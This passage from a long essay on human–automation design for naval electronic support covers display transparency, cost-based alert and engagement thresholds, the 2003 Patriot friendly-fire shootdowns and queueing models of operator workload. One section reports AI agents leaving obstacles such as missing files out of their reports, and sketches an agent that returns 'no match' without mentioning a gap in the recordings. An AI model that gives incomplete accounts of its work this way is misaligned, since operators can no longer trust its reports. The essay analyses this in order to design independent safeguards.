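Vogl and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the multitasking and warning-light scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. The table here removes the minus signs. The aviators did better on both tasks with the transparent display, and these were the only two workload measures on which the displays differed significantly. Rated workload was almost the same. The display had a clear effect in a combined test of all the workload measures (p = 0.002), but which display was better has to be read from the individual scores.

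The projection scores also favour the transparent display, by 0.63 to 0.29 on average. The researchers scored numerical answers by how far they were from the truth, so the original conclusion could still hold if they never reversed those scores, because a low number would then be good. But they state that higher scores mean better awareness. Either they misread the direction of some scores or their table contains an error, and the published figures don't show which.

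The comprehension result does agree with the table. With forced handoffs, comprehension was 0.70 on the opaque display and 0.57 on the transparent one. With voluntary handoffs, the difference was small, 0.85 against 0.82.

Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension on both displays, but this may be partly due to the questions. One question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and aviators who had made those decisions themselves would remember them better. Even so, the result is useful because an operator who has to approve a name change will at least know that the name changed. However, each request interrupts the operator and has to come at a suitable moment.

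The evidence on trust comes mostly from where the aviators looked. They looked at the automated fuel task more when handoffs were forced than when they were voluntary, and the researchers interpreted this as distrust. Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions. But with forced handoffs, the software could return the task at any moment, so the aviators had reason to watch it however well the automation was performing.

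### Why the studies disagree

If the table is right, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the aviators did better on several measures with the transparent display. The loss of comprehension still needs explaining, as do the other studies that found no benefit.

Time pressure may explain the difference. The aviators had four tasks to do at once, while the students made one decision at a time and had up to 25 seconds for each. *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019) found that transparency changed neither people's trust in an automated aid nor how often they handed a task over to it. Lehman suggests that the main task may have kept them too busy to use anything beyond the aid's recommendation.

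However, being busy doesn't seem to be enough by itself to remove the benefit of transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the vehicle task, including one that added other tasks and one that studied time pressure. In those experiments, transparency still made people's use of the advice more accurate, without slowing their decisions or increasing their reported workload.

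The content of the display probably matters more. The students' charts showed the adviser's working for the decision they were making. The aviators' panel showed when the software would take over a task but not how well it was doing that task, so they couldn't tell from the panel whether it was handling the radio properly. The software aimed for a score of only about 80% on most tasks. The equivalent in electronic support would be a panel that shows the software's estimate of how busy the operator is but leaves out the second-best library match. The aviators' panel also let them adjust the system, so the study compared more information and more control with less of both.

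Reviews of the wider literature don't give a simple answer either. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance. Her main analysis combined ten studies that compared showing one additional type of information with withholding it. Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these ten studies do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average.

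That does not show that it has no effect. Ten studies with different tasks and displays could easily miss a modest benefit, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or whether journals had favoured positive results. In her own experiment, 24 engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning system. Showing them the system's reasons also did not detectably improve their performance, trust, reliance or workload.

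A larger meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens covers 81 studies. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among the evidence that transparency can improve people's use of automation. The two reviews are compatible if transparency helps with some displays and tasks but not reliably. A designer therefore can't assume that a new panel will help, and should be able to name a decision it would improve.

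### Who chooses the level

The simplest choice is to show everyone the same fixed level of detail. Operators learn where to look, and people at different consoles can discuss a symbol knowing that they see the same things. But one level has to serve both a quiet night and a crowded strait, so it will often show too much or too little.

Detail on demand comes closest to the rule in the 2002 paper. The screen stays clear, and the operator opens the reasoning for a symbol when they want it. But they have to suspect something first. In an invented example, the software gives 100 names during a watch, and 10 are wrong. Ten names look odd to the operator, and three of those are wrong. If the operator opens the detail for all ten, they catch at most three of the ten errors.

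Now suppose the software marks every name that has a close second match. It marks 20 names, and seven of them are wrong. An operator who opens all 20 can catch as many as seven errors but has to make ten more checks. This is a good reason to combine the two approaches, with a small permanent mark that prompts the operator to ask for more information.

With presets, operators choose a level in advance, when they have time to think, such as a full display for a quiet watch and a reduced one for a busy watch. But a preset is also a mode, and it's easy to forget which one is active. If a position has no area of uncertainty drawn around it, the fix could be precise or the preset could be hiding the area. The next person on watch may also inherit a preset without knowing it. The display should therefore always show which preset is active, and the console could ask the incoming operator to confirm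 it.

The last option is for the software to adjust the level itself. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built and tested such a system. Online participants searched simulated buildings, 15 per mission, and chose light or heavy armour for each one. A robot advised them and was right 70% of the time. Half the buildings had gunmen inside. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen.

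At low transparency, participants saw only the robot's report and advice. Medium transparency added a bar showing the robot's sensor reading, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

When the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance that it was wrong, so light armour would take $3 + 0.30 \times 20 = 9$ seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Without more evidence, the best policy was to wear heavy armour every time and ignore the robot. Light armour is better only if the chance of gunmen is below 20%. The images mattered because they could help people find the buildings where this was true.

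Using data from 196 people, Akash and colleagues built a model in which a person's trust and workload are each either low or high. It infers trust from whether the person agrees with the robot, and workload from how long they take to respond. The software then picks the level of transparency that it expects to give the highest total reward:

$$R = \zeta R_T + (1-\zeta) R_W$$

Here $R_T$ penalises time lost through the choice of armour, $R_W$ penalises slow responses, and $\zeta$ sets the balance between them. With $\zeta = 0.50$, the software never showed the images. With $\zeta = 0.91$ or $0.95$, it showed them when it estimated that trust was very probably high, so that people would check the advice instead of just accepting it.

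The researchers tested this on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. A constant high level led to the best decisions but slower responses than a constant low or medium level. The automatic versions fell between constant low and constant high on both measures. The version with $\zeta = 0.91$ led to better decisions but slower responses than a constant medium level. Automatic adjustment gave the designer finer control over the trade-off between accuracy and speed but didn't remove it.

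The model also treats trust as almost the same thing as agreement. It assumes that a person with high trust agrees about 98% of the time and a person with low trust disagrees more than 99% of the time. A participant who had worked out that heavy armour was always the safer choice would therefore look distrustful whenever the robot reported an empty building.

Akash and colleagues also note that they estimated the model from people who saw one constant level per mission, so it does not account for any effect of changing the level from one building to the next. If a panel appeared and disappeared according to a hidden estimate of an electronic support operator's state, the operator would face mode changes that nobody commanded. Designers who want automatic adjustment could reduce this risk by letting the software add information but never remove it, and by showing what triggered each change.

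### When the level people want is the wrong one

People judge a display partly by whether it makes them feel they understand, but that feeling can be misleading. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and colleagues in which people who saw more of a machine-learning system's reasoning performed worse but reported understanding it better. A clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, especially to operators who rarely find out the correct answer.

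Operators can also ask for less detail than they need, because extra detail always takes time to read but rarely helps. Suppose reading the second-best match for each of 200 symbols takes 3 seconds per symbol. That adds up to ten minutes of a watch and might expose one error. An operator could reasonably find this a nuisance and turn it off, but the ten minutes would be worthwhile if the error concerned a missile. The operator on the USS Stark made a similar choice when he turned off his alarm.

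The 2002 rule therefore needs a lower limit. Operators should be able to get more detail whenever they want, but a few facts should be impossible to hide. For electronic support, these could include a recent change of name, a position based on a single bearing, and any part of the band that the receiver is not searching. The list has to stay short, because operators soon stop noticing facts that are always on the screen.

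Operators can also learn some of how the automation works before the watch. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told people in advance which features of a simulated ship-collision task an imperfect decision aid used for its recommendations. People then followed the aid more often and performed better. Explaining in advance takes up no screen space and suits facts that stay the same, such as which measurements the software compares with the library, but it can't cover events during the watch, such as what happened to a particular symbol at 10:42.

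### When the account leaves something out

All three levels depend on the automation reporting its own work completely. In the vehicle experiment, a student could find an omission by comparing the chart with the map. Without a second source, an operator can't tell whether a report with no problems is accurate or has left one out.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported such omissions by AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks and then report back. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's conduct can improve while its reports get worse. Instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

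Suppose an electronic support operator asks an agent to search the last hour of recordings for a certain radar. Ten minutes of the recordings are missing, and the agent reports only that it found no match. The operator would conclude that the radar had been silent for the whole hour. Asking for more detail might not help, because the agent could accurately explain how it searched the other fifty minutes without mentioning the gap.

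Instructions to report obstacles are useful, but only if the agent follows them. A stronger safeguard is to track coverage independently of the agent. Ordinary software can log which recordings the agent opened and which parts of the band the receiver covered, and the display can put "50 of 60 minutes searched" next to the answer. The console can also require an entry for anything the agent could not do, so that a missing entry shows as a blank.

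A log also has gaps, because it records only the events that someone thought to include. It would show a complete search even if the radar's signal had been too weak for the receiver to detect. The display can show the minimum signal strength needed for detection, so that the operator reads "no match" as "no match above this strength".

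## Setting alerts and authority by the cost of an error

Designers have to choose that minimum signal strength. If they lower it, the receiver detects fainter radars but also reports more noise as radars. The same choice arises wherever software acts on uncertain evidence, whether it sounds a tone or launches a missile. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so setting it involves criticality, one of the four properties in the 2002 paper by Cook and colleagues.

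### When to act on uncertain evidence

Suppose the evidence gives a probability $p$ that a signal is a threat. Acting on a harmless signal costs $C_{\text{false}}$, failing to act on a threat costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and correct outcomes cost nothing. On average, acting costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and doing nothing costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

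In an illustrative case, a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless notification and as bad as a wrongful automatic engagement, such as firing on a friendly aircraft. The system should then notify the operator whenever $p$ exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, but engage only when $p$ exceeds 50%. When $p$ is 10%, it should therefore alert the operator but not engage.

Nobody can measure the harm from these errors exactly, but rough estimates are often good enough. If a miss is 25 times as harmful as a notification, the alert threshold moves to about 4%, and at 100 times it moves to about 1%. A 10% probability of a problem still justifies an alert in both cases.

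A bigger weakness is that the rule treats an alert as preventing the loss. The operator still has to notice the alert and respond in time. If they do so for a fraction $h$ of real threats, an alert to a real threat avoids an average of only $h\,C_{\text{miss}}$. With $h = 0.5$, the threshold for notifying rises from 2% to nearly 4%.

The operator's chance of success matters even more for automatic engagement, because the system could notify the operator instead of firing. Let a needless notification cost 1, and let a miss and a wrongful engagement each cost 50. If a notified operator never fires on a friendly aircraft (a generous assumption), automatic engagement is the cheaper choice when

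$$p > \frac{49}{49 + 50(1-h)}$$

| Share of real threats the operator would handle in time | Engage automatically above |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Half | 66% |
| Nine in ten | 91% |

If the operator has time to deal with the threat well, a system should therefore be nearly certain before it acts alone. If the operator has no chance of responding in time, roughly even odds are enough. Operators sometimes fire on friendly aircraft, which would lower the last two thresholds.

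### Why most alerts can be false

As with the "unknown" label for new radars, the share of alerts that are true depends on how common the real cases are. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, a track being the software's running record of one object or emitter. The detector flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. For 100,000 tracks, these invented rates give:

| | Alert | No alert |
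|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are true, or about 9%. An operator who has heard that the detector is "99% accurate" could easily expect nearly all of them to be true. If one track in 20 were hostile, 84% of the same detector's alerts would be true, so habits that operators form on a quiet patrol can be badly wrong in a war.

Under the cost rule, a 9% probability justifies notifying the operator but is far too low to justify automatic engagement. A second check with the same error rates would raise the probability to 91%, but only if its errors were independent of the detector's. If both rely on the same group of pulses, the probability could stay near 9%.

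### How operators respond to false alarms and misses

The cost rule treats each alert separately, but earlier alerts affect how operators respond to later ones, as when the USS Stark's operator silenced his alarm. The cost of a needless alert should include this effect. If that raises the cost from 1 to 5, the threshold for notifying becomes 5/55, or 9.1%, and the alerts in the example fall just below it.

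False alarms and misses should in theory affect different behaviour. False alarms give operators a reason to ignore alerts or respond slowly, while misses give them a reason to watch the underlying data when there is no alert. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students who did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to affect only what the students did when the aid was silent. False alarms affected what they did both during alerts and during silence, and hurt overall performance more.

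This may be because a false alarm is easy to notice and makes the whole aid seem unreliable. The imbalance is probably larger in electronic support, where misses often go undiscovered. Designers who rely on operators' complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms and may raise the alert threshold too far. They need to count the misses themselves, using recordings whose contents are already known.

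Graded alerts allow a low threshold without making every alert equally urgent. Suppose the system in the example divides its 1,098 alerts into 150 "likely" ones, of which 80 are true, and 948 "possible" ones, of which 19 are true. The operator can then find 81% of the detected threats by examining only the "likely" alerts, which are 14% of the total. Only 2% of the "possible" alerts are true, which barely justifies showing them, so a silent mark on the symbol might be enough.

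*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested alarms whose colour or spoken wording showed how likely a signal was. People also had a tracking task, and the graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

Graded alerts seem to help operators decide where to look first more than they help them weigh the evidence correctly. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how an aid presented its judgements and found no change in how much people depended on it. They note that people with automated aids often perform well below the statistical ideal. Tatasciore and colleagues' confidence labels similarly changed which advice students rejected but not their overall accuracy. Two or three grades, each with its own response, would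 probably be more useful than a finely divided scale.

### The strategies in the 2002 paper

Cook and colleagues use a table of automation strategies to connect criticality with design. The table has six rows but five distinct strategies, which differ in how much the system detects and in whether it responds, prepares a response or only notifies the operator.

Preparing a response is a useful middle option because it saves the operator time and leaves the final decision to them. With a miss still costing 50, and an invented cost of 5 for preparing a response nobody needs, the cost rule gives:

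| What the system does | Cost if the signal is harmless | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|
| Notifies the operator | 1 | 2% |
| Prepares a response for the operator to approve | 5 | 9% |
| Responds by itself | 50 | 50% |

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. They support the general idea of matching the strategy to what is at stake, but they don't require a different strategy for every row of the paper's table, since two tasks can have the same ratio of costs.

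A single criticality rating combines the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a late or omitted one, though the two push the threshold for acting in opposite directions. Warning of a missile and firing at one are both highly critical, because a mistake in either can kill people. But a needless warning does little harm, so the system should warn on weak evidence, whereas firing at the wrong target can do as much harm as failing to fire at a missile. A designer who relies on the rating alone could give the system the same authority over both tasks. To tell whether each assignment in the table is right, the designer needs to estimate the two harms separately.

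Designers also have to consider the response when choosing how much a system detects. A system designed to detect everything will accept weaker evidence, so a smaller share of its detections will be real. When 9% of detections are real, responding automatically to all of them is worthwhile only if a wrongful response does less than about a tenth as much harm as a miss. Broad detection therefore suits notification, while automatic response usually needs a stricter test. The same software can do both by showing doubtful tracks to the operator and acting automatically only on the few tracks that pass the stricter test.

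### Which part of the work to automate

Whether a system notifies or acts is one instance of a broader choice. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that automation can do into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different level:

| Stage | Example in electronic warfare |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searching the band and recording pulses |
| Analysing information | Sorting pulses and naming the emitter |
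| Deciding | Recommending or selecting a response |
| Acting | Carrying out the response |

*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability on Simulated Luggage Screening Performance* (Liechty, 2019) makes a simpler division between an input aid, which helps an operator gather information, and an output aid, which helps them decide and select an action. For a luggage screener, a mark on a suspicious area of an X-ray would presumably be an input aid, and advice to search the bag would be an output aid.

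Errors at the later stages of automation seem to do more harm. Results from Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman suggest that unreliable automation is more damaging when it aids decisions than when it supplies information. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) later combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance, but it tended to reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

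A plausible reason is that operators who receive a decision, rather than only information, can skip working out what to do, and so lose a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. They also get out of practice, which makes them slower to take over.

The meta-analysis combines stage and level into a single measure of how much is automated, so it can't fully separate the effect of automating a later stage from the effect of automating any stage more heavily. Its results also don't imply that early-stage automation is safe for electronic support, where operators see the world only through the output of the first two stages. If sorting goes wrong, an operator who makes every later decision personally can still choose the wrong response.

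Keeping the decision with a human therefore protects against bad recommendations more than against bad symbols. Protecting against bad symbols requires a separate source of evidence.

### Setting authority before the mission

When a threat appears, operators can't reconsider how much authority the automation should have. Reising and Taylor proposed setting that authority in advance for each phase of a mission, so that operators decide while they have time to think and know what to expect later.

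The cost rule explains why the phases should differ. Threats are rarer in some phases than in others, and operators have more time in some than in others. An invented plan for a ship might look like this:

| Phase | Likely conditions | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Almost all signals civilian, plenty of time | Notify |
| Passing a disputed coast | Mixed signals, some time | Notify, and prepare a response for approval |
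| Under missile attack | Many threats, almost no time | Respond to tracks that pass a strict test, unless the operator stops it |

Each phase is also a mode, so the console should always show which one is active, as it should with display presets.

A harder problem is that the plan can be wrong. If the ship is "under missile attack" according to the plan but many friendly aircraft are nearby, the system has authority that its designers meant for other conditions. Operators can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to each grant of authority. For example, an automatic response might require a working data link and current identification codes, and the system would request approval if either were missing.

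### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can shoot down both aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot crews track objects with their own radar and do not perform electronic support, but they too see the world through software. Their control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

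The best public account of the Tornado accident is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. On 22 March 2003, the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

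Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broader criteria let a system identify more kinds of missile, but also make it misclassify more aircraft as missiles.

The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles, but the symbol that appeared showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had the system send the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no answer.

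The crew probably took this as confirmation, but it added very little because the software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria. A transponder fault that prevented one reply would probably prevent the next, so the second check was not independent of the first.

The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The Tornado's crew didn't know, because the cockpit might not show certain power failures. Ground staff had checked the encrypted IFF code before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew had to know about the failure to use it.

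Nothing warned the aircrew that their aircraft did not appear friendly, or the Patriot crew that a friendly aircraft might not be identifying itself.

The Patriot crew could fire without approval from headquarters. Their main task was to protect ground troops from missile attack, but the rules of engagement also let them fire in self-defence. Stricter obedience to these rules would not have saved the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) likewise told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules.

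The crew had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence reports that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also reports that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The simple cost rule leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the crew put the chance of a real missile at 60% and considered both errors equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. Firing at once has an expected loss of 0.40. Now suppose that waiting 20 seconds would identify 80% of friendly aircraft but let 5% of real missiles through. The expected loss from waiting is $0.40 \times 0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better unless it would let through more than about half of the real missiles. A probability above 50% is therefore not enough reason to fire immediately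 when more evidence is on the way. The true figures for that night aren't public, so this example doesn't show that the crew should have waited.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although the codes would have helped only if the fault had left that part of the transponder working.

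Less is public about the loss of the F/A-18. The Patriot software classified the jet as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. A second crew is a weak safeguard if the symbols it sees come from the same kind of software.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in the war. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

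Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would be a remarkably low error rate in most settings. The same two errors were 18% of all engagements (2 of 11), because there were only nine real missiles. *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (Hawley, 2008) gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

The 82% success rate easily passes the 50% test that applies when both kinds of error are equally harmful, but it is misleading because it combines two functions. Nine of the ten tracks that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were missiles. If the total of 11 is complete, the only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is far too few to estimate an error rate, but the good record against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the anti-radiation classification deserved the same trust.

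The Defense Science Board said the operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army trained operators to trust the software. It thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. This is consistent with setting authority by the cost of an error, since in a heavy attack a track that looks threatening is more likely to be a real threat, and operators have less time to handle it themselves.

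The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. This is reasonable but may not be enough. In the Tornado case, a human made the decision to fire, and everything they saw supported it. More control helps only if operators have independent evidence and the skill to use it. Twelve years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' situation-awareness skills atrophy, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Ministry of Defence similarly found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

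After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended two changes that would not have required better judgement from anyone under pressure: every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every way the transponder could fail. With either in place, the aircrew would probably have learned of the fault minutes or hours before it mattered.

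The self-defence rules could also have accounted for the battery's situation. They applied in full even though the battery had no direct link to headquarters and only some of its identification codes. The rules could require a crew without a link to hold fire until the last moment when an interception is still likely to succeed, and the console could count down to that moment. A total ban on firing without a link would go too far, because an enemy could then disable the battery by cutting its communications.

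## Matching the pace of the automation to the operator

A countdown on the console helps only if the operator has time to look at it, which depends on pace, the last of the four properties in the 2002 paper. Designers often judge pace by the operator's average workload, but that average can be moderate even on a watch that includes a serious overload.

### Why average workload misleads

In a hypothetical four-hour watch, alerts arrive six times a minute during the 20 minutes the ship takes to pass through a strait, and once every five minutes the rest of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the watch's 164 alerts arrive in those 20 minutes. If each alert takes 15 seconds to judge, the operator is busy for 41 minutes, or 17% of the watch. But in the strait the operator can judge only four alerts a minute, so at least 40 are waiting by the end, and the newest will wait about ten minutes.

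Automation can make an operator's workload more uneven by helping in quiet periods and adding work in busy ones. The psychologist Earl Wiener called this "clumsy automation". *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload. Slides from a later talk by Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, list one drawback as less time looking outside near airports, where pilots are busiest.

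Woods and Sarter explain the pattern with their escalation principle. When events speed up or go wrong, people have to monitor, decide and communicate more, so any effort the interface requires comes when they can least spare it. A console that required the operator to confirm every merger of two tracks would have this fault, because it would interrupt constantly in a strait but rarely in the open sea.

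Users can hide such faults by working around them. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* describes a new computer system in heart-surgery operating rooms, where staff adapted both the system and their own tasks to get the work done. A designer who saw only that the surgeries went smoothly could conclude the system was fine.

Quiet periods cause a different problem. A Flight Safety Foundation (1989) article calls monitoring very reliable cockpit automation a classic vigilance task, a long watch for rare events, which people do badly. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) points out that military work often consists of long inactivity followed by a burst of urgent decisions, when operators have to reorient themselves while a lot of information arrives at once. An operator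 will therefore probably need more than 15 seconds to handle the first alert after three quiet hours.

Giving operators some real work in quiet periods may help. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes a 1996 experiment in which people monitored simulated engines with automatic help. After a period of monitoring by hand, they were about 66% better at detecting automation failures. An electronic support operator could occasionally measure and name a signal before seeing the software's answer.

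The form of an alert also affects the operator's awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched autonomous ground and air vehicles for rare hazards. Tactile cues, with or without visual cues, gave them better awareness than visual cues alone and did not increase their workload.

### Working out whether the operator can keep up

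Designers can check the pace before they build the console:

1. Measure how fast events arrive in the busiest scenes, minute by minute.
2. Measure how long operators take to judge each kind of event, including how much the times vary.
3. Work out how soon each kind needs an answer, counting back from the last moment when a response would still work.
4. Estimate the share of answers that will come too late.

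The last step needs some queueing theory. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and an operator who is never idle could judge them at an average rate $\mu$. In the simplest model, the mean time from an alert's arrival to its answer is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

and the share of answers that take longer than a deadline $t$ is

$$P = e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$$

With judgements that average 15 seconds, $\mu$ is four a minute. For a 60-second deadline, the model gives:

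| Alerts a minute | Operator busy | Mean time to an answer | Answers later than 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20 seconds | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 30 seconds | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 60 seconds | 37% |
| 3.6 | 90% | 150 seconds | 67% |

Increasing the rate from 3 alerts a minute to 3.6 adds only 20% more alerts, but it makes the mean time from an alert's arrival to its resolution two and a half times as long. The operator clears any backlog in their spare time, which the extra alerts cut from 15 seconds a minute to 6.

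The delays come from irregular arrivals and judgement times. If alerts arrived exactly 20 seconds apart and each took exactly 15 seconds to judge, the operator would still be busy 75% of the time, but every answer would come 15 seconds after its alert. If alerts arrived at random at the same average rate and each still took exactly 15 seconds to judge, the mean time to an answer would be 37.5 seconds. Making judgement times more uniform, for example by letting operators set aside a hard case and return to it, therefore reduces delays even if the average judgement time stays the same.

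The model assumes that:

- alerts arrive independently of each other, at a steady average rate
- judgement times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones
- one operator takes the alerts one at a time, in order of arrival, and never drops any
- the rates last long enough for the queue to settle.

Real alerts often come in clusters, as when one ship switches on several radars, which makes waits longer. Operators under pressure also hurry or skip alerts, which shortens waits but probably causes more errors. The last assumption matters most at high rates. At 3.6 alerts a minute, a queue that starts empty takes more than an hour to approach its long-run average, so a ten-minute burst at that rate would cause shorter waits than the table suggests. The model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how long a particular operator will take.

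Cutting the number of alerts can't prevent every late judgement, because in this model about 2% of judgements take longer than a minute even with no queue. Short deadlines make the problem much worse. According to Cummings and colleagues, the Patriot's automatic mode gives operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. An operator whose judgements average 15 seconds would miss that deadline 37% of the time, even with no queue.

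The model also leaves out how much the operator has to keep in mind. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets came quickly or slowly. Designers therefore need to test the number of tracks on the screen as well as the rate of alerts.

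### What each remedy costs

Suppose alerts arrive at 3.6 a minute and the designer tries one remedy at a time. The assumed effects are invented, and the times come from the same model:

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Mean time to an answer | Answers after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 150 seconds | 67% |
| Group related alerts | 2.4 groups a minute, 18 seconds each | 64 seconds | 39% |
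| Rank alerts | One in six is urgent and goes first | 31 seconds if urgent, 174 if not | 11% of urgent ones |
| Delay minor alerts | Half wait for a quieter period | 27 seconds for the rest | 11% of the rest |
| Warn earlier | Deadline becomes 120 seconds | 150 seconds | 45% |
| Slow the machine's own requests | 3 alerts a minute | 60 seconds | 37% |
| Transfer tasks to the machine | Software handles a third | 38 seconds for the rest | 20% of the rest |

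Grouping repeated alerts about one track is safer than grouping alerts about different tracks, because an operator may glance at a group of fishing boats and miss a warship among them. The software may also group alerts using the same sorting that mixed up the two radars.

Ranking doesn't reduce the work. The mean wait over all alerts is still 150 seconds, so urgent alerts wait less only because others wait longer. If the software wrongly ranks a missile as minor, the operator will on average reach it later than with no ranking. Designers can limit this delay by raising an alert's rank as it ages.

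Delaying minor alerts works only if a quieter period follows. At 3.6 alerts a minute, the operator has only six spare seconds a minute, so the delayed alerts would pile up until the busy period ended. A short delay can also spare the operator alerts that clear by themselves, but it leaves less time to respond to the real ones before their deadlines.

Earlier warnings usually rest on weaker evidence, so they tend to bring more false alerts. At 3 alerts a minute with a 60-second deadline, 37% of answers are late. Warning a minute earlier extends the deadline to 120 seconds, but if it also raises the rate to 3.6 alerts a minute, 45% of answers are late.

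Designers can slow only the events that the machine itself produces, such as search results or requests to confirm a merger. NuScale, a US reactor company, divided its automatic plant start-up into sequences. According to O'Hara and Higgins, operators check the plant at the end of each sequence before starting the next. Their review also describes an experiment in which an aid slowed the simulated targets and simplified a display when operators were overloaded. The operators' performance improved by 50%, but an aid could not slow real missiles.

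Transferring tasks gives a lot of relief, but it costs operators practice and awareness, and saves little if they check every result.

Before trying any of these, designers should look for alerts that nobody needs. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%.

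### Alarm limits from the process industries

There are published limits on alarm rates for refineries and chemical plants, partly because of accidents in which operators faced too many alarms. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, describes a five-hour barrage of alarms before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery. HSE asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

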